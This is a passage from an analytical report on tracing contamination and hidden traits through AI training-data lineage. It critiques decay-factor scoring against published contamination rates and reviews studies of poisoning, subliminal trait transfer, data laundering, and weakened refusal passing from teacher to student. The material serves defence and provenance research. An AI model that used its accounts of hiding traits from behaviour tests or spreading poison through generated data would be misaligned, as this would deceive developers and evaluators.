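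California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers don't have to name the model that generated the synthetic data.

Neither law requires developers to disclose which earlier datasets their training data was derived from. A developer could name SYNTHETIC-2 as a training dataset without mentioning that it descends from Omni-MATH. Benchmarks are also much smaller than most training datasets, so a benchmark used directly in training would rarely reach the European threshold. Both laws apply to developers of models or AI systems, so someone who only publishes datasets doesn't have to list the sources they were derived from.

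The summaries can still supply some edges from datasets to models. The European template can also reveal which models generated a developer's synthetic data, information that Li and colleagues' graph cannot represent.

### Why models that write data must be nodes

Li and colleagues' graph has no nodes for models, so a teacher model that writes new answers to old questions appears only as a "distillation" label on an edge. This is enough to trace leaked test questions, but not faults that come from the teacher.

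Suppose two dataset makers start with unrelated questions and both use DeepSeek R1 to write the answers. If R1 has a harmful behavior, both datasets may inherit it, but a graph that contains only datasets would not connect them. If the graph also included R1 as a flagged source, each dataset would be one hop from it. The teacher model is often easy to identify. For example, the 83 starting datasets include QwQ-LongCoT-130K, Raiden-DeepSeek-R1 and alpaca-gpt4, whose names identify their teachers.

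If a derivation graph has no nodes for models, generated data can look original. Li and colleagues list three CAMEL-AI datasets, on physics, chemistry and biology, among those with no recorded sources, but Longpre and colleagues classify them as model-written text. The list also includes a dataset from Magpie, a project that generates training data by giving a model an almost empty prompt and letting it write both the question and the answer. No earlier dataset supplied the questions, so the model is the only parent a graph could show.

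Adding the models won't be enough unless someone also records what they generated. Han and colleagues' graph has edges for four ways of making one model from another: fine-tuning, merging, compressing, and attaching a small set of extra weights called an adapter. It doesn't cover distillation, and Han and colleagues describe detecting such hidden links as an open research question. They point to methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights or behaviour, which might eventually help when documentation is missing.

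Model nodes also add a hop. Text that a model writes is two hops from the model's training dataset, while a copy of that dataset is one hop away. A single decay factor would therefore treat the model's text like a copy of a copy, even though copying changes nothing and a model may change almost every word.

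## Does measured contamination fall with each hop?

Contamination falls with distance on average, but datasets at the same distance vary so much that a fixed decay factor poorly predicts the contamination of any one dataset. The evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who used their reconstructed graph to find datasets downstream of five benchmarks, then searched those datasets for the benchmarks' questions. They counted a question only if its text matched exactly. They didn't compare answers, so a leaked question still counted if a later dataset maker had replaced its answer.

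Besides Omni-MATH, the benchmarks were TheoremQA (questions that require applying a theorem), SciBench (college-level science problems), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table shows each dataset's benchmark coverage, arranged by shortest path from the benchmark. Some names are shortened.

| Benchmark (questions) | One hop | Two hops | Three or four hops |
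|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (4,406) | Skywork-OR1 96.80%, DeepScaleR 79.48%, Big-Math 57.97%, Light-R1 2.77% | Caco-1.3M 37.95%, AM-Thinking 28.94%, SYNTHETIC-2 23.01%, Fast-Math-R1 4.86% | |
| TheoremQA (799) | Open-Platypus 70.59%, MathInstruct 66.96% | OpenHermes-2.5 62.33%, OpenThoughts2 8.89% | AM-Thinking 46.43% (three), OmniThought-0528 4.38% (four) |
| SciBench (690) | Open-Platypus 76.23% | OpenHermes-2.5 66.09% | |
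| LiveCodeBench (101) | DeepCoder 88.12% | AM-Thinking 44.55% | |
| TruthfulQA (817) | UltraFeedback 99.27% | | |

The nine rates at one hop average about 71% and range from 3% to 99%. The eight at two hops average about 35% and range from 5% to 66%. Li and colleagues do not report these averages, which were calculated from the published rates.

The sample is also small and selective. The 19 rates come from only 15 datasets, and AM-Thinking supplied three of the rates. Li and colleagues started from popular datasets, and every dataset with a published rate contained some exact matches.

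If a dataset's only connection to a benchmark runs through one parent, it can't contain more of the benchmark's questions than that parent does, so coverage along a single route can only stay level or drop. The usefulness of a distance score depends on whether coverage drops by a similar amount at each hop.

A lot of contamination remains after two hops. Caco-1.3M inherited 1,672 Omni-MATH questions, even though seven of its eight creators also co-wrote the lineage study. If they missed that many, other dataset makers probably could too.

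Leaks at this distance may also affect how people choose training data. *OpenDataArena* ranks datasets by how much they improve a model, and it put AM-Thinking first for mathematics and third for code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its nine mathematics benchmarks include Omni-MATH, and its four coding benchmarks include LiveCodeBench. If every leaked question went from wrong to right and each benchmark counted equally, the leaks would account for about 3 of the 37.7 points gained on the mathematics average and 11 of the 18.5 gained on the coding average. Remembering these questions could explain more than half of the gain in code but only a small part of the gain in mathematics.

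### Testing a fixed decay factor

Skywork-OR1 and Light-R1 are both one hop from Omni-MATH, so both score 0.85 for it under TrustRank's usual decay factor of 0.85. But Skywork-OR1 contains 4,265 of the benchmark's questions, while Light-R1 contains 122.

Adding up the routes doesn't separate them either. Skywork-OR1 has a second route of two hops through DeepScaleR, which brings its total to 1.57. Light-R1 has a second route of three hops, through DeepScaleR and a small dataset called LIMO, which brings its total to 1.46. DeepScaleR has only its direct link, so its total stays at 0.85. The sum therefore ranks Light-R1, with 3% coverage, well above DeepScaleR, with 79%.

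The score can also be misleading within a single dataset. AM-Thinking is two hops from Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench and three hops from TheoremQA, so its score is lowest for TheoremQA, even though that is the benchmark it covers most fully.

One way to test a decay factor is to treat the score as a prediction of coverage, so that a score of 0.85 at one hop means 85% coverage. The table shows how far these predictions are, on average, from the 19 published rates. The factor of 0.64 fits these rates best by least squares.

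| Prediction | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Decay factor of 0.85 | 29 |
| Decay factor of 0.5 | 25 |
| Decay factor of 0.64 | 20 |
| 51% for every dataset, regardless of distance | 27 |

The usual factor of 0.85 does slightly worse than ignoring distance and using a flat 51%. Even the best factor is off by 20 percentage points on average, and it would probably do worse on new datasets because it was chosen to fit these ones. The flat figure was also fitted to these datasets, since it is the average of the 19 rates.

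Distance does better at ranking datasets. Thirty-one pairs of datasets have published rates for the same benchmark but lie at different distances from it, and in 26 of them the nearer dataset has the higher coverage. Another 14 pairs are at equal distances, so the score can't order them. With one flagged source and the maximum rule, every decay factor between 0 and 1 gives the same ranking, so the choice of factor doesn't affect which datasets to check first. It does matter when adding scores from several routes or setting a cut-off.

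Four of the five wrong orderings involve Light-R1, whose direct link to Omni-MATH may be an error in the graph. LIMO contains 817 problems, enough to supply all 122 of Light-R1's Omni-MATH questions. If the direct link is wrong, Light-R1 is three hops from the benchmark, which makes its low coverage much less surprising, and Fast-Math-R1, which draws on Light-R1, is four hops away. Correcting this one link would leave only two of 37 comparisons in the wrong order and raise the one-hop average to about 79%. The link may instead be correct, with Light-R1 taking only a few questions directly from Omni-MATH. The published rates fit either explanation.

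### How much passes along each edge

A decay factor assumes that every edge passes on the same share of taint. The share an edge actually passed on is its carry-over rate. For benchmark questions, this rate can be estimated by dividing the number found in the new dataset by the number found in its parent. The estimate works best when the questions could have reached the new dataset only through that parent.

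For an edge that starts at the benchmark, the carry-over rate is the new dataset's coverage. The next table gives estimates for later edges, again calculated from Li and colleagues' counts.

| Edge | Benchmark | Questions in parent | Questions in new dataset | Carry-over rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Platypus → OpenHermes-2.5 | TheoremQA | 564 | 498 | 0.88 |
| Open-Platypus → OpenHermes-2.5 | SciBench | 526 | 456 | 0.87 |
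| OpenHermes-2.5 → AM-Thinking | TheoremQA | 498 | 371 | 0.74 |
| DeepCoder → AM-Thinking | LiveCodeBench | 89 | 45 | 0.51 |
| Big-Math → AM-Thinking | Omni-MATH | 2,554 | 1,275 | 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1 → SYNTHETIC-2 | Omni-MATH | 4,265 | 1,014 | 0.24 |
| MathInstruct → OpenThoughts2 | TheoremQA | 535 | 71 | 0.13 |
| Light-R1 → Fast-Math-R1 | Omni-MATH | 122 | 214 | 1.75 |

Open-Platypus and MathInstruct have similar TheoremQA coverage, at 71% and 67%. OpenHermes-2.5, one hop from Open-Platypus, has 62%, while OpenThoughts2, one hop from MathInstruct, has 9%. OpenHermes-2.5 evidently kept most of the TheoremQA questions in Open-Platypus, whereas OpenThoughts2 kept few exact copies of those in MathInstruct. The counts don't show whether OpenThoughts2 omits the other questions or includes them in reworded form.

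Caco-1.3M isn't in the table because it has two contaminated parents. DeepScaleR and Big-Math contain 6,056 Omni-MATH questions in total, counting shared questions twice, but the benchmark has only 4,406, so at least 1,650 must be in both. Together they contain between 3,502 and 4,406 different Omni-MATH questions, so Caco-1.3M kept between 38% and 48% of them, assuming it had no other source.

Fast-Math-R1's rate of 1.75 can't be a true carry-over rate, because a dataset can't inherit 214 questions from a parent that contains only 122. At least 92 must have come from somewhere else, unless exact matching missed some Omni-MATH questions in Light-R1 because of their format. Fast-Math-R1 also draws directly on OpenR1-Math-220k, for which Li and colleagues give no Omni-MATH rate. However, they describe Light-R1 as a superset of OpenR1-Math-220k, in which case this second route would add no questions.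 Either Light-R1 includes only part of OpenR1-Math-220k, or the extra questions have a source that isn't in the graph.

If a carry-over rate measured with one benchmark also held for others, someone could search for one benchmark's questions at both ends of an edge and use the result to estimate carry-over for the rest. This works well between Open-Platypus and OpenHermes-2.5. The TheoremQA rate predicts that 464 SciBench questions passed to OpenHermes-2.5, and 456 did.

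The next edge, from OpenHermes-2.5 to AM-Thinking, is less encouraging. AM-Thinking has 74% as many TheoremQA questions as OpenHermes-2.5. If SciBench questions carried over at the same rate, it should contain about 340 of them, but Li and colleagues list no SciBench rate for it. Perhaps its makers chose parts of OpenHermes-2.5 that contained TheoremQA questions but not SciBench ones, or the list of rates may be incomplete.

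### Datasets with no published rate

The contaminated paths in the study connect 32 pairs of a benchmark and a downstream dataset, and 13 of those pairs have no published contamination rate. The rate is missing for 12 of the 14 pairs three or more hops apart, but for only one of the 18 pairs within two hops.

A missing rate might mean that a search found nothing or that nobody ran one. If all the missing rates were zero, average coverage would fall from about 31% at two hops to 9% at three and 1% at four, which would support scoring by distance much more strongly than the published rates alone do. If the datasets were never searched, there is almost no evidence about contamination beyond two hops.

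LIMO is the only dataset within two hops without a measured contamination rate. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose its 817 problems from tens of millions of candidates. They first discarded problems that a small model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that stronger models often failed, and balanced the selection across areas of mathematics. None of these steps compares the problems with benchmarks, and selecting for difficulty might even favour olympiad questions like those in Omni-MATH.

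However, LIMO has only 817 problems, so it could contain at most 18.5% of Omni-MATH's 4,406. A decay factor of 0.85 gives it a score of 0.72, the same as Caco-1.3M. The path to LIMO is also uncertain. Li and colleagues trace it through DeepScaleR, but Ye and colleagues name NuminaMath-CoT, past AIME problems and MATH, a collection of competition problems, as their sources. They also mention several unnamed sources, which could include DeepScaleR.

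The second case is DeepMath-103K, which lies four hops below both TheoremQA and SciBench. The path runs through Open-Platypus, OpenHermes-2.5 and WebInstructSub, a large collection of questions from the web. According to *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the dataset used only the part of WebInstructSub that came from Math StackExchange, a website where people discuss mathematics problems. Questions that entered WebInstructSub through OpenHermes-2.5 were probably in other parts, so the path may exist without having brought any TheoremQA questions into DeepMath-103K.

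He and colleagues also decontaminated their data by meaning. They used an embedding search to find the five questions from 14 benchmarks most similar to each candidate problem, and discarded the candidate if a language-model judge found that it copied or paraphrased any of them. The 14 benchmarks included Omni-MATH but not TheoremQA or SciBench. If DeepMath-103K contains no questions from TheoremQA or SciBench, the likely reason is the choice of source, because the decontamination would catch their questions only where they overlap with the listed benchmarks.

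A single score couldn't represent this well, because the decontamination justifies a lower score for Omni-MATH but not for TheoremQA. The score for TheoremQA should depend on which rows were taken from WebInstructSub, and a graph of whole datasets doesn't record that.

ScaleDiff-Math, one hop below DeepMath-103K, has no contamination rate for TheoremQA or SciBench. If no questions from those benchmarks reached DeepMath-103K, none could have reached ScaleDiff-Math by this path. The missing rates for WebInstructSub are harder to explain, because it is closer to the benchmarks and its parent, OpenHermes-2.5, contains most of both. Searching WebInstructSub for the 799 TheoremQA questions would show whether contamination stops there.

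Li and colleagues' rates show that contamination upstream often carries over into derived datasets, but their conclusion that it "inevitably cascades" is too strong. A maker can select clean rows from a contaminated source, as probably happened with DeepMath-103K.

### What exact matching leaves out

The published rates come from exact matching, which doesn't count reworded questions. If a dataset's maker reworded every Omni-MATH question, the measured coverage would fall to 0%, but a model could still learn the answers from the reworded versions.

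This makes the fall from 71% to 35% harder to interpret. Some questions probably disappeared because makers left them out, while others may still be there in different words. Someone may edit the text again at each hop, so exact matches would become rarer with distance even if no maker removed a question. The true decline could therefore be smaller than the measured one.

Reworded test questions do get into published datasets. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a dataset of paraphrased questions that the model's developers built from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. Paraphrased test questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, got in as well. The developers had watched the model's benchmark scores throughout this stage of training and seen no sudden jump. They found the problem only after releasing the first version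 of their report, and then published a corrected dataset without the items derived from four affected benchmarks. A correct provenance graph would put the original dataset one hop from GPQA, but a search for exact matches could report almost no coverage.

Searching by meaning can make the opposite mistake. He and colleagues started with 2.87 million questions, taken only from the training portions of public datasets. Their search still matched 90% of the 2024 AIME problems and 76.6% of MATH500, a widely used set of competition problems. Some of these matches are weak. In one published example, the AIME problem is to count the paths across an 8-by-8 grid that change direction exactly four times. The matching question is to count the routes across a 20-by-20 grid, with no condition on turns, and someone could answer it without being able to solve the AIME problem. Discarding extra questions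 is a sensible precaution when building a dataset, but the 90% probably overstates how many AIME problems had leaked.

Li and colleagues list three advantages of tracing lineage over comparing texts. One is that the graph groups related datasets into families and reveals common ways of building them, which has little to do with finding contamination. Another is that comparing the ancestors of two datasets takes far less work than comparing millions of rows. In He and colleagues' check, which has five candidate matches for each of 2.87 million questions, a language model might have to make up to 14 million comparisons. Checking whether a path connects two of the 430 datasets in Li and colleagues' graph takes a computer almost no time. But someone first has to build the graph, and Li and colleagues don't report how much work that took or how long either method took to run.

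A derivation link also still holds after a question is reworded, which is a good reason to record derivation. But Li and colleagues didn't test whether their graph leads to reworded questions that a text search would miss. They used the graph to choose datasets, then searched those for exact copies. Anyone who already had those datasets and the list of Omni-MATH questions could have found the same copies without the graph.

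The published rates therefore support a more limited claim, that the graph can identify which datasets are worth searching and which benchmarks to look for in them. Even this claim needs a comparison that Li and colleagues don't provide. They give rates only for datasets downstream of a benchmark, so readers can't tell how often datasets with no recorded path from it contain the same questions. If those datasets were nearly as contaminated, distance in the graph would be of little use for choosing what to search.

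A fairer test would search by meaning for benchmark questions in two groups of datasets, one with recorded paths from the benchmark and one without. The groups should be similar in subject and size, since a large collection of olympiad problems is likely to include some benchmark questions whatever its sources. People would also need to check the matches by hand so that loosely related problems aren't counted as leaks. If coverage by meaning fell with each hop and was lower in the datasets without paths, the case for scoring by distance would be much stronger.

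Some developers already treat provenance as evidence that a single item is contaminated. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving model, counts an exact provenance link to a benchmark item as a confirmed match, just like an identical statement. For each confirmed match, the developers remove the whole original example and any repeated copies made from it. A person reviews approximate matches in wording. The decision does not depend on the number of steps between an item and the benchmark.

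## What survives when a model rewrites the data?

When a poisoned model writes new training data, the planted content mostly disappears, but a model's habits can last much longer. In one experiment, a preference for owls persisted through ten generations of models that trained only on numbers.

### Planted examples mostly disappear

Suppose an attacker plants examples that teach a model to praise one politician whenever anyone mentions him. Another developer then asks the model a large set of ordinary questions and trains a new model on the answers. The planted praise can reach the new dataset only through questions about that politician, and the set may contain hardly any.

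In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether several standard kinds of poisoning pass from a model into the data it writes. The attacks worked well on the models, but less than 0.1% of the data those models wrote contained poisoned content. The researchers also checked over 4.3 million questions of the kind developers use to generate data, and at most 0.24% of the questions in any collection were about a poisoned topic. Adding more poison to the first model's training data doesn't help, because the attacker still can't choose the second developer's questions. However, Liang and colleagues also showed that poison can spread through model-written data when the attack is designed to do so.

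For ordinary poisoning, a decay factor of 0.85 would greatly overstate the danger of the new dataset. But the true rate depends on the questions, and would probably be much higher for questions about politics than for questions about mathematics.

### Traits in unrelated data

Subliminal learning doesn't require prompts related to the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed it on through numbers.

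The transfer usually fails when the teacher and student were fine-tuned from different base models. According to a post by Anthropic, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. In a simplified version, the teacher and student start with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount v. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jv, where J is a table of how much each part of the output changes with each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJv. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

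v · JᵀJv = |Jv|² ≥ 0

The overlap is a square, so it can't be negative, and a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. Training on a list of numbers can therefore move the student toward the teacher, just as training on a sentence about owls can. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J, and the overlap could be negative. The theorem gives only the direction of the change, so we can't use it to predict how strong a trait will be in the student.

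### Faithful paraphrases

A trait can also pass through a rewrite that keeps the meaning of the original. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal. They then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They kept only the paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and removed any that contained words associated with the animal.

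They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal. For dolphins and eagles, they repeated the experiment with sentences that insulted the animal, including one that called dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how many percentage points more often the first copy named the animal as its favourite than the second did.

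| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

Gisler and colleagues tested only one small model, and only two of the five animal preferences passed strongly. But those two passed even when the text contradicted them.

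Comparing texts wouldn't help here. A search by meaning, which can find reworded test questions, would match both teachers' paraphrases to the original sentences, so it wouldn't show which paraphrases were harmless. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where data came from and testing the teacher directly. Anyone who found the trait in the teacher could then look up the datasets it wrote.

### Ten generations trained on numbers

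In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait over many hops. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that answered various questions by naming the owl. The fine-tuned model, the first teacher, continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only answers made of digits and punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and that copy wrote the numbers for the next generation. Only the first teacher in each chain trained on text about owls.

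The researchers ran three chains to the tenth generation. They asked every model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. All 180 answers from the three teachers mentioned owls. The count fell to 100 (55.6%) in the first generation and 38 (21.1%) in the tenth. The original model didn't mention owls in any of 300 answers.

Vo and colleagues also compared the models' activations, the numbers each layer of a network produces as it processes a question. They measured how the owl teachers' activations differed from the original model's, then how far each later model had shifted in the same direction. For each chain, they calculated that direction from the other two chains' teachers, so that the chain's own teacher didn't define it. By this measure, the tenth generation still had about 57.5% of its teacher's shift.

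The table compares both results with TrustRank's usual decay factor. The values marked "about" come from rates of change that Vo and colleagues report.

| Generation | 0.85^k | Share of answers mentioning owls | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.556 | about 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.444 | about 0.30 | about 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.211 | 0.575 |
| 30 | 0.008 | not tested | 0.51 (extrapolated) |

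The decay factor almost matches the answers at generation ten, but only by coincidence. It predicts a 15% loss at every hop, but the actual loss was 44% at the first hop and averaged about 10% at each hop after that. The first hop was the only one where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. A separate rate for that hop would fit these chains much better.

The internal measure fits a power law:

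internal measure ≈ 0.74 × k^(−0.11)

This curve falls by about 7% each time the number of generations doubles, so the percentage loss from generation ten to twenty is the same as from one to two. Vo and colleagues fitted the curve to the first seven generations, and it predicted the next three to within 0.002. Extended to generation thirty, it gives 0.51, whereas multiplying by 0.85 each generation would give 0.85^30, which is below 0.01. Nobody has run a chain that long, so the extrapolation could be badly wrong.

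The answers are too noisy to show what would happen to them in later generations. Vo and colleagues fitted one curve that falls towards zero and another that levels off at 23%. At generation thirty, the first would give about 3% and the second 23%. The second curve fits slightly better, but it levels off above the 21.1% they measured at generation ten.

### A trait that a behaviour test misses

The internal shift can remain even when the behaviour disappears. Vo and colleagues trained every student with Qwen's usual system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. When they tested the tenth generation without that prompt, none of the 180 answers mentioned owls, although the internal shift was still there for every question.

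To test whether the remaining shift mattered, they subtracted the original model's activations from each tenth-generation student's, then added the difference to the original model's activations while it answered. At the strongest setting they report, about 19% of its answers mentioned owls, even without the system prompt. None did when the shift came from a chain whose first teacher had no preference for owls.

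A developer who tested these students without the system prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that the trait was gone. But nobody has tested whether a student that never mentions owls can still pass the preference to its own students.

### How far the owl result generalises

Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced many usable number lists. They had trained eight teachers in the same way except for random variation. All eight mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate chain, the teacher replied mostly in words, so few of its answers passed the filter, and the trait was not transmitted. A score based on hops would not distinguish that chain from the other three.

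The training method may matter too. Vo and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights W₀, the result is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α controls the size of the correction. The number r is called the rank. A table with 3,584 rows and columns has about 12.8 million weights, but a correction of rank 16, the rank Vo and colleagues used, needs only about 115,000 numbers.

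Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and vanished under full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. They concluded that it was a fragile side effect of LoRA settings.

A reply titled *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* disputes this. It points out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, at every rank. With a suitable learning rate for each rank and up to a million examples, traits transferred at every rank and under full fine-tuning. High ranks needed much more data, and 40 passes over the same 10,000 examples worked less well than two passes over 25,800 different ones. Full fine-tuning may therefore offer little protection when a synthetic dataset is large.

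The students in Vo and colleagues' chains all had the same base model as their teacher, which is the easiest case for passing on a trait. Ordinary text can sometimes also carry a trait between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used such text to transfer positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism and New York City. Gisler and colleagues note that some related wording remained in that data after filtering, so a careful text search might have found that wording.

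Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that data can carry a trait even if the teacher writes none of it. In their method, a model with a trait selects examples from an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers, and a student trained on the selection can acquire the trait, even when it has a different base model. Vo and colleagues cite the paper's conjecture that number lists transfer traits poorly between models because different models represent numbers differently. If so, judging by the failures with numbers may underestimate what ordinary language can carry.

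### Different traits, different carry-over rates

The owl experiment can't supply one carry-over rate for all traits. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests, to several different degrees. Each teacher then answered 1,000 harmless questions, and a student with the same base model trained on the answers. The researchers tested teachers and students on 100 harmful requests and calculated

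τ = (tainted student − control student) / (weakened teacher − normal teacher)

where each term is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. The control student had trained on the normal teacher's answers. The ratio τ is a carry-over rate for one hop from teacher to student.

| Model | Weakened teacher complied | Student complied | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
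| Qwen2.5 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |
| Llama-2 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The rate depends on the model and on how badly compromised the teacher is. Little passed to the Llama-2 student until its teacher complied with nearly every request. Each test used only 100 requests, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear.

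König and colleagues tested only one round and left open whether the effect builds up over several. Judging roughly from their figures, if a Qwen2.5 student that complied with 60% of requests had the same effect on the next student as the teacher that complied with 59%, the next student would comply with about 25%. Another round would bring this down to about 12%, not far above the control student's 6%. This would be a much faster decline than the owl preference showed, but a student with a trait may not behave like a teacher that researchers have artificially weakened.

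Some traits hold steady or grow. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, repeatedly trained models on text written by the previous generation. Unlike the number lists, this text could express the trait openly. They tested seven traits, including flattery, cynicism about people and a mystical tone. When each generation started again from the original model, most traits faded or stayed about the same, and the mystical tone lasted for 20 rounds in some runs. When models were trained on free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

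The main exception was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour chosen answers over rejected ones. When each generation started from the previous generation's weights and learned to prefer that generation's answers, traits often grew with each round. The growth mostly stopped when each generation started from the original model. A decay factor below 1 can't represent a trait that grows. A graph that records only where the data came from wouldn't distinguish these two set-ups, so it would also need to record which model's weights each generation started from.

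### Test knowledge without test questions

Before the research on subliminal learning, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji showed in *Data Laundering* (2024) that a student model can learn the answers to a test from data that contains none of its questions. They trained a very small language model on the test questions of GPQA until it answered 95% of them correctly. This teacher then assigned a probability to each possible answer in MedMCQA, a separate set of medical exam questions, and a student learned to reproduce those probabilities. The student scored about 74% on GPQA. A similar model trained on the medical questions without the teacher's probabilities scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

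Each student then became the next teacher, five times in a row. In one version, the students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. In the other, the teacher's probabilities had a weight of 60% and the correct medical answers had a weight of 40%.

| Student | Teacher's probabilities only | Mixed with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.75% | 70.71% |
| 2 | 73.23% | 65.66% |
| 3 | 73.23% | 63.64% |
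| 4 | 70.71% | 57.07% |
| 5 | 72.22% | 54.04% |

From the first student to the fifth, the part of the score above guessing fell by only about 5% in the first version and 36% in the second. A decay factor of 0.85 would give a 48% drop over the same four hops. These are single runs with tiny models, and the students received more information than they would from ordinary written answers, so the rates probably don't apply to most synthetic datasets. Larger Llama models gained much less, scoring between 30% and 39% on GPQA.

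Benchmark coverage would be misleading for a dataset like this. Searching the medical questions for copies of GPQA questions would correctly find none, but a student could still learn the GPQA answers from the teacher's labels. Later work on subliminal learning found that traits can also pass through written output, but it doesn't show that answers to a whole test would pass as easily.

### What an edge must record

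When a model writes a dataset, the danger depends partly on which model is trained on it. The dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases can change another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but they might have little effect on a student with a different base model. A single score for the dataset can't account for this difference. The edge from a teacher to a dataset should be labeled with the teacher and its base model, so that a developer can compare that base model with the one they plan to train.

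For example, QwQ-32B, which wrote many of the answers in the Olmo fine-tuning set, belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family, while Olmo 3 has its own base model. A hidden trait in those answers would probably pass more easily to another Qwen model than to Olmo 3. A leaked test question in the same data could help either model, since both can learn from readable text. The edge therefore also needs a separate carry-over rate for each kind of taint.

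A developer who describes a trait too narrowly could miss it. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher instructed to like emerald could make a student favour green even more than emerald. They compared sets of 30 related traits, and in 75.3% of 900 tests, some other trait in the set increased more than the teacher's own. Chance alone would produce this result about 97% of the time, so the teacher's trait did often transfer. But a test for that trait alone could easily miss the larger change.

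Some edges should also start from models that didn't write anything in the dataset. The examples that Aden-Ali and colleagues selected would look like a direct copy of part of an older dataset, so the record should name the model that chose them. Models that grade a student's answers matter too. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model that favoured one animal scored them. The students moved detectably towards the judge's preference in 17 of 46 usable set-ups. The shifts were small, roughly 7% in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

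Records of teachers and base models can also help developers find traits nobody has thought to test for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, fine-tuned the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher, then looked for a change in the weights that all the datasets produced. The hidden preference varied much less across datasets than the skills they taught, so the researchers could isolate and largely remove it. Their method requires several datasets known to share a teacher, which a provenance graph could identify.

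A single dataset can sometimes reveal a hidden trait without such records. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would make a model most likely to write a given set of numbers. The instruction they recovered named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. The method also found the trait in some datasets that hadn't passed it to a student, so a model trained on data with a detectable trait won't necessarily acquire that trait.

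## Does mixing in clean data make tainted data harmless?

Adding clean rows to a tainted dataset always lowers the share of tainted data, but in experiments on language models it reduced the harm from some kinds of taint and not others. The haircut rule, which spreads stolen coins evenly over a transaction's outputs, would count any such mixing as an improvement.

### Two measures of one leak

The two measures of contamination can differ widely, as they do for Caco-1.3M. Li and colleagues found 1,672 Omni-MATH questions in it, or 37.95% of the benchmark. If each question takes up one row, and the dataset has the 1.3 million rows its name suggests, those questions make up only about 0.13% of the corpus, roughly 1/300 of the benchmark figure.

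That ratio doesn't depend on how badly the dataset leaks. With k leaked questions, one row each, in a dataset of N rows, and a benchmark of B questions,

coverage / corpus share = (k/B) / (k/N) = N/B

Here N/B is 1,300,000/4,406, or about 295, and would be the same if only ten questions had leaked. Large datasets therefore look clean when measured by corpus share, almost regardless of what they contain. For example, all 30 problems of the 2024 AIME would make up about 0.002% of a dataset this size.

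Adding clean rows would lower the corpus share but not the coverage. It would take experiments to find out whether a model trained on the larger dataset would gain less from the leak.

### Models can forget leaked questions

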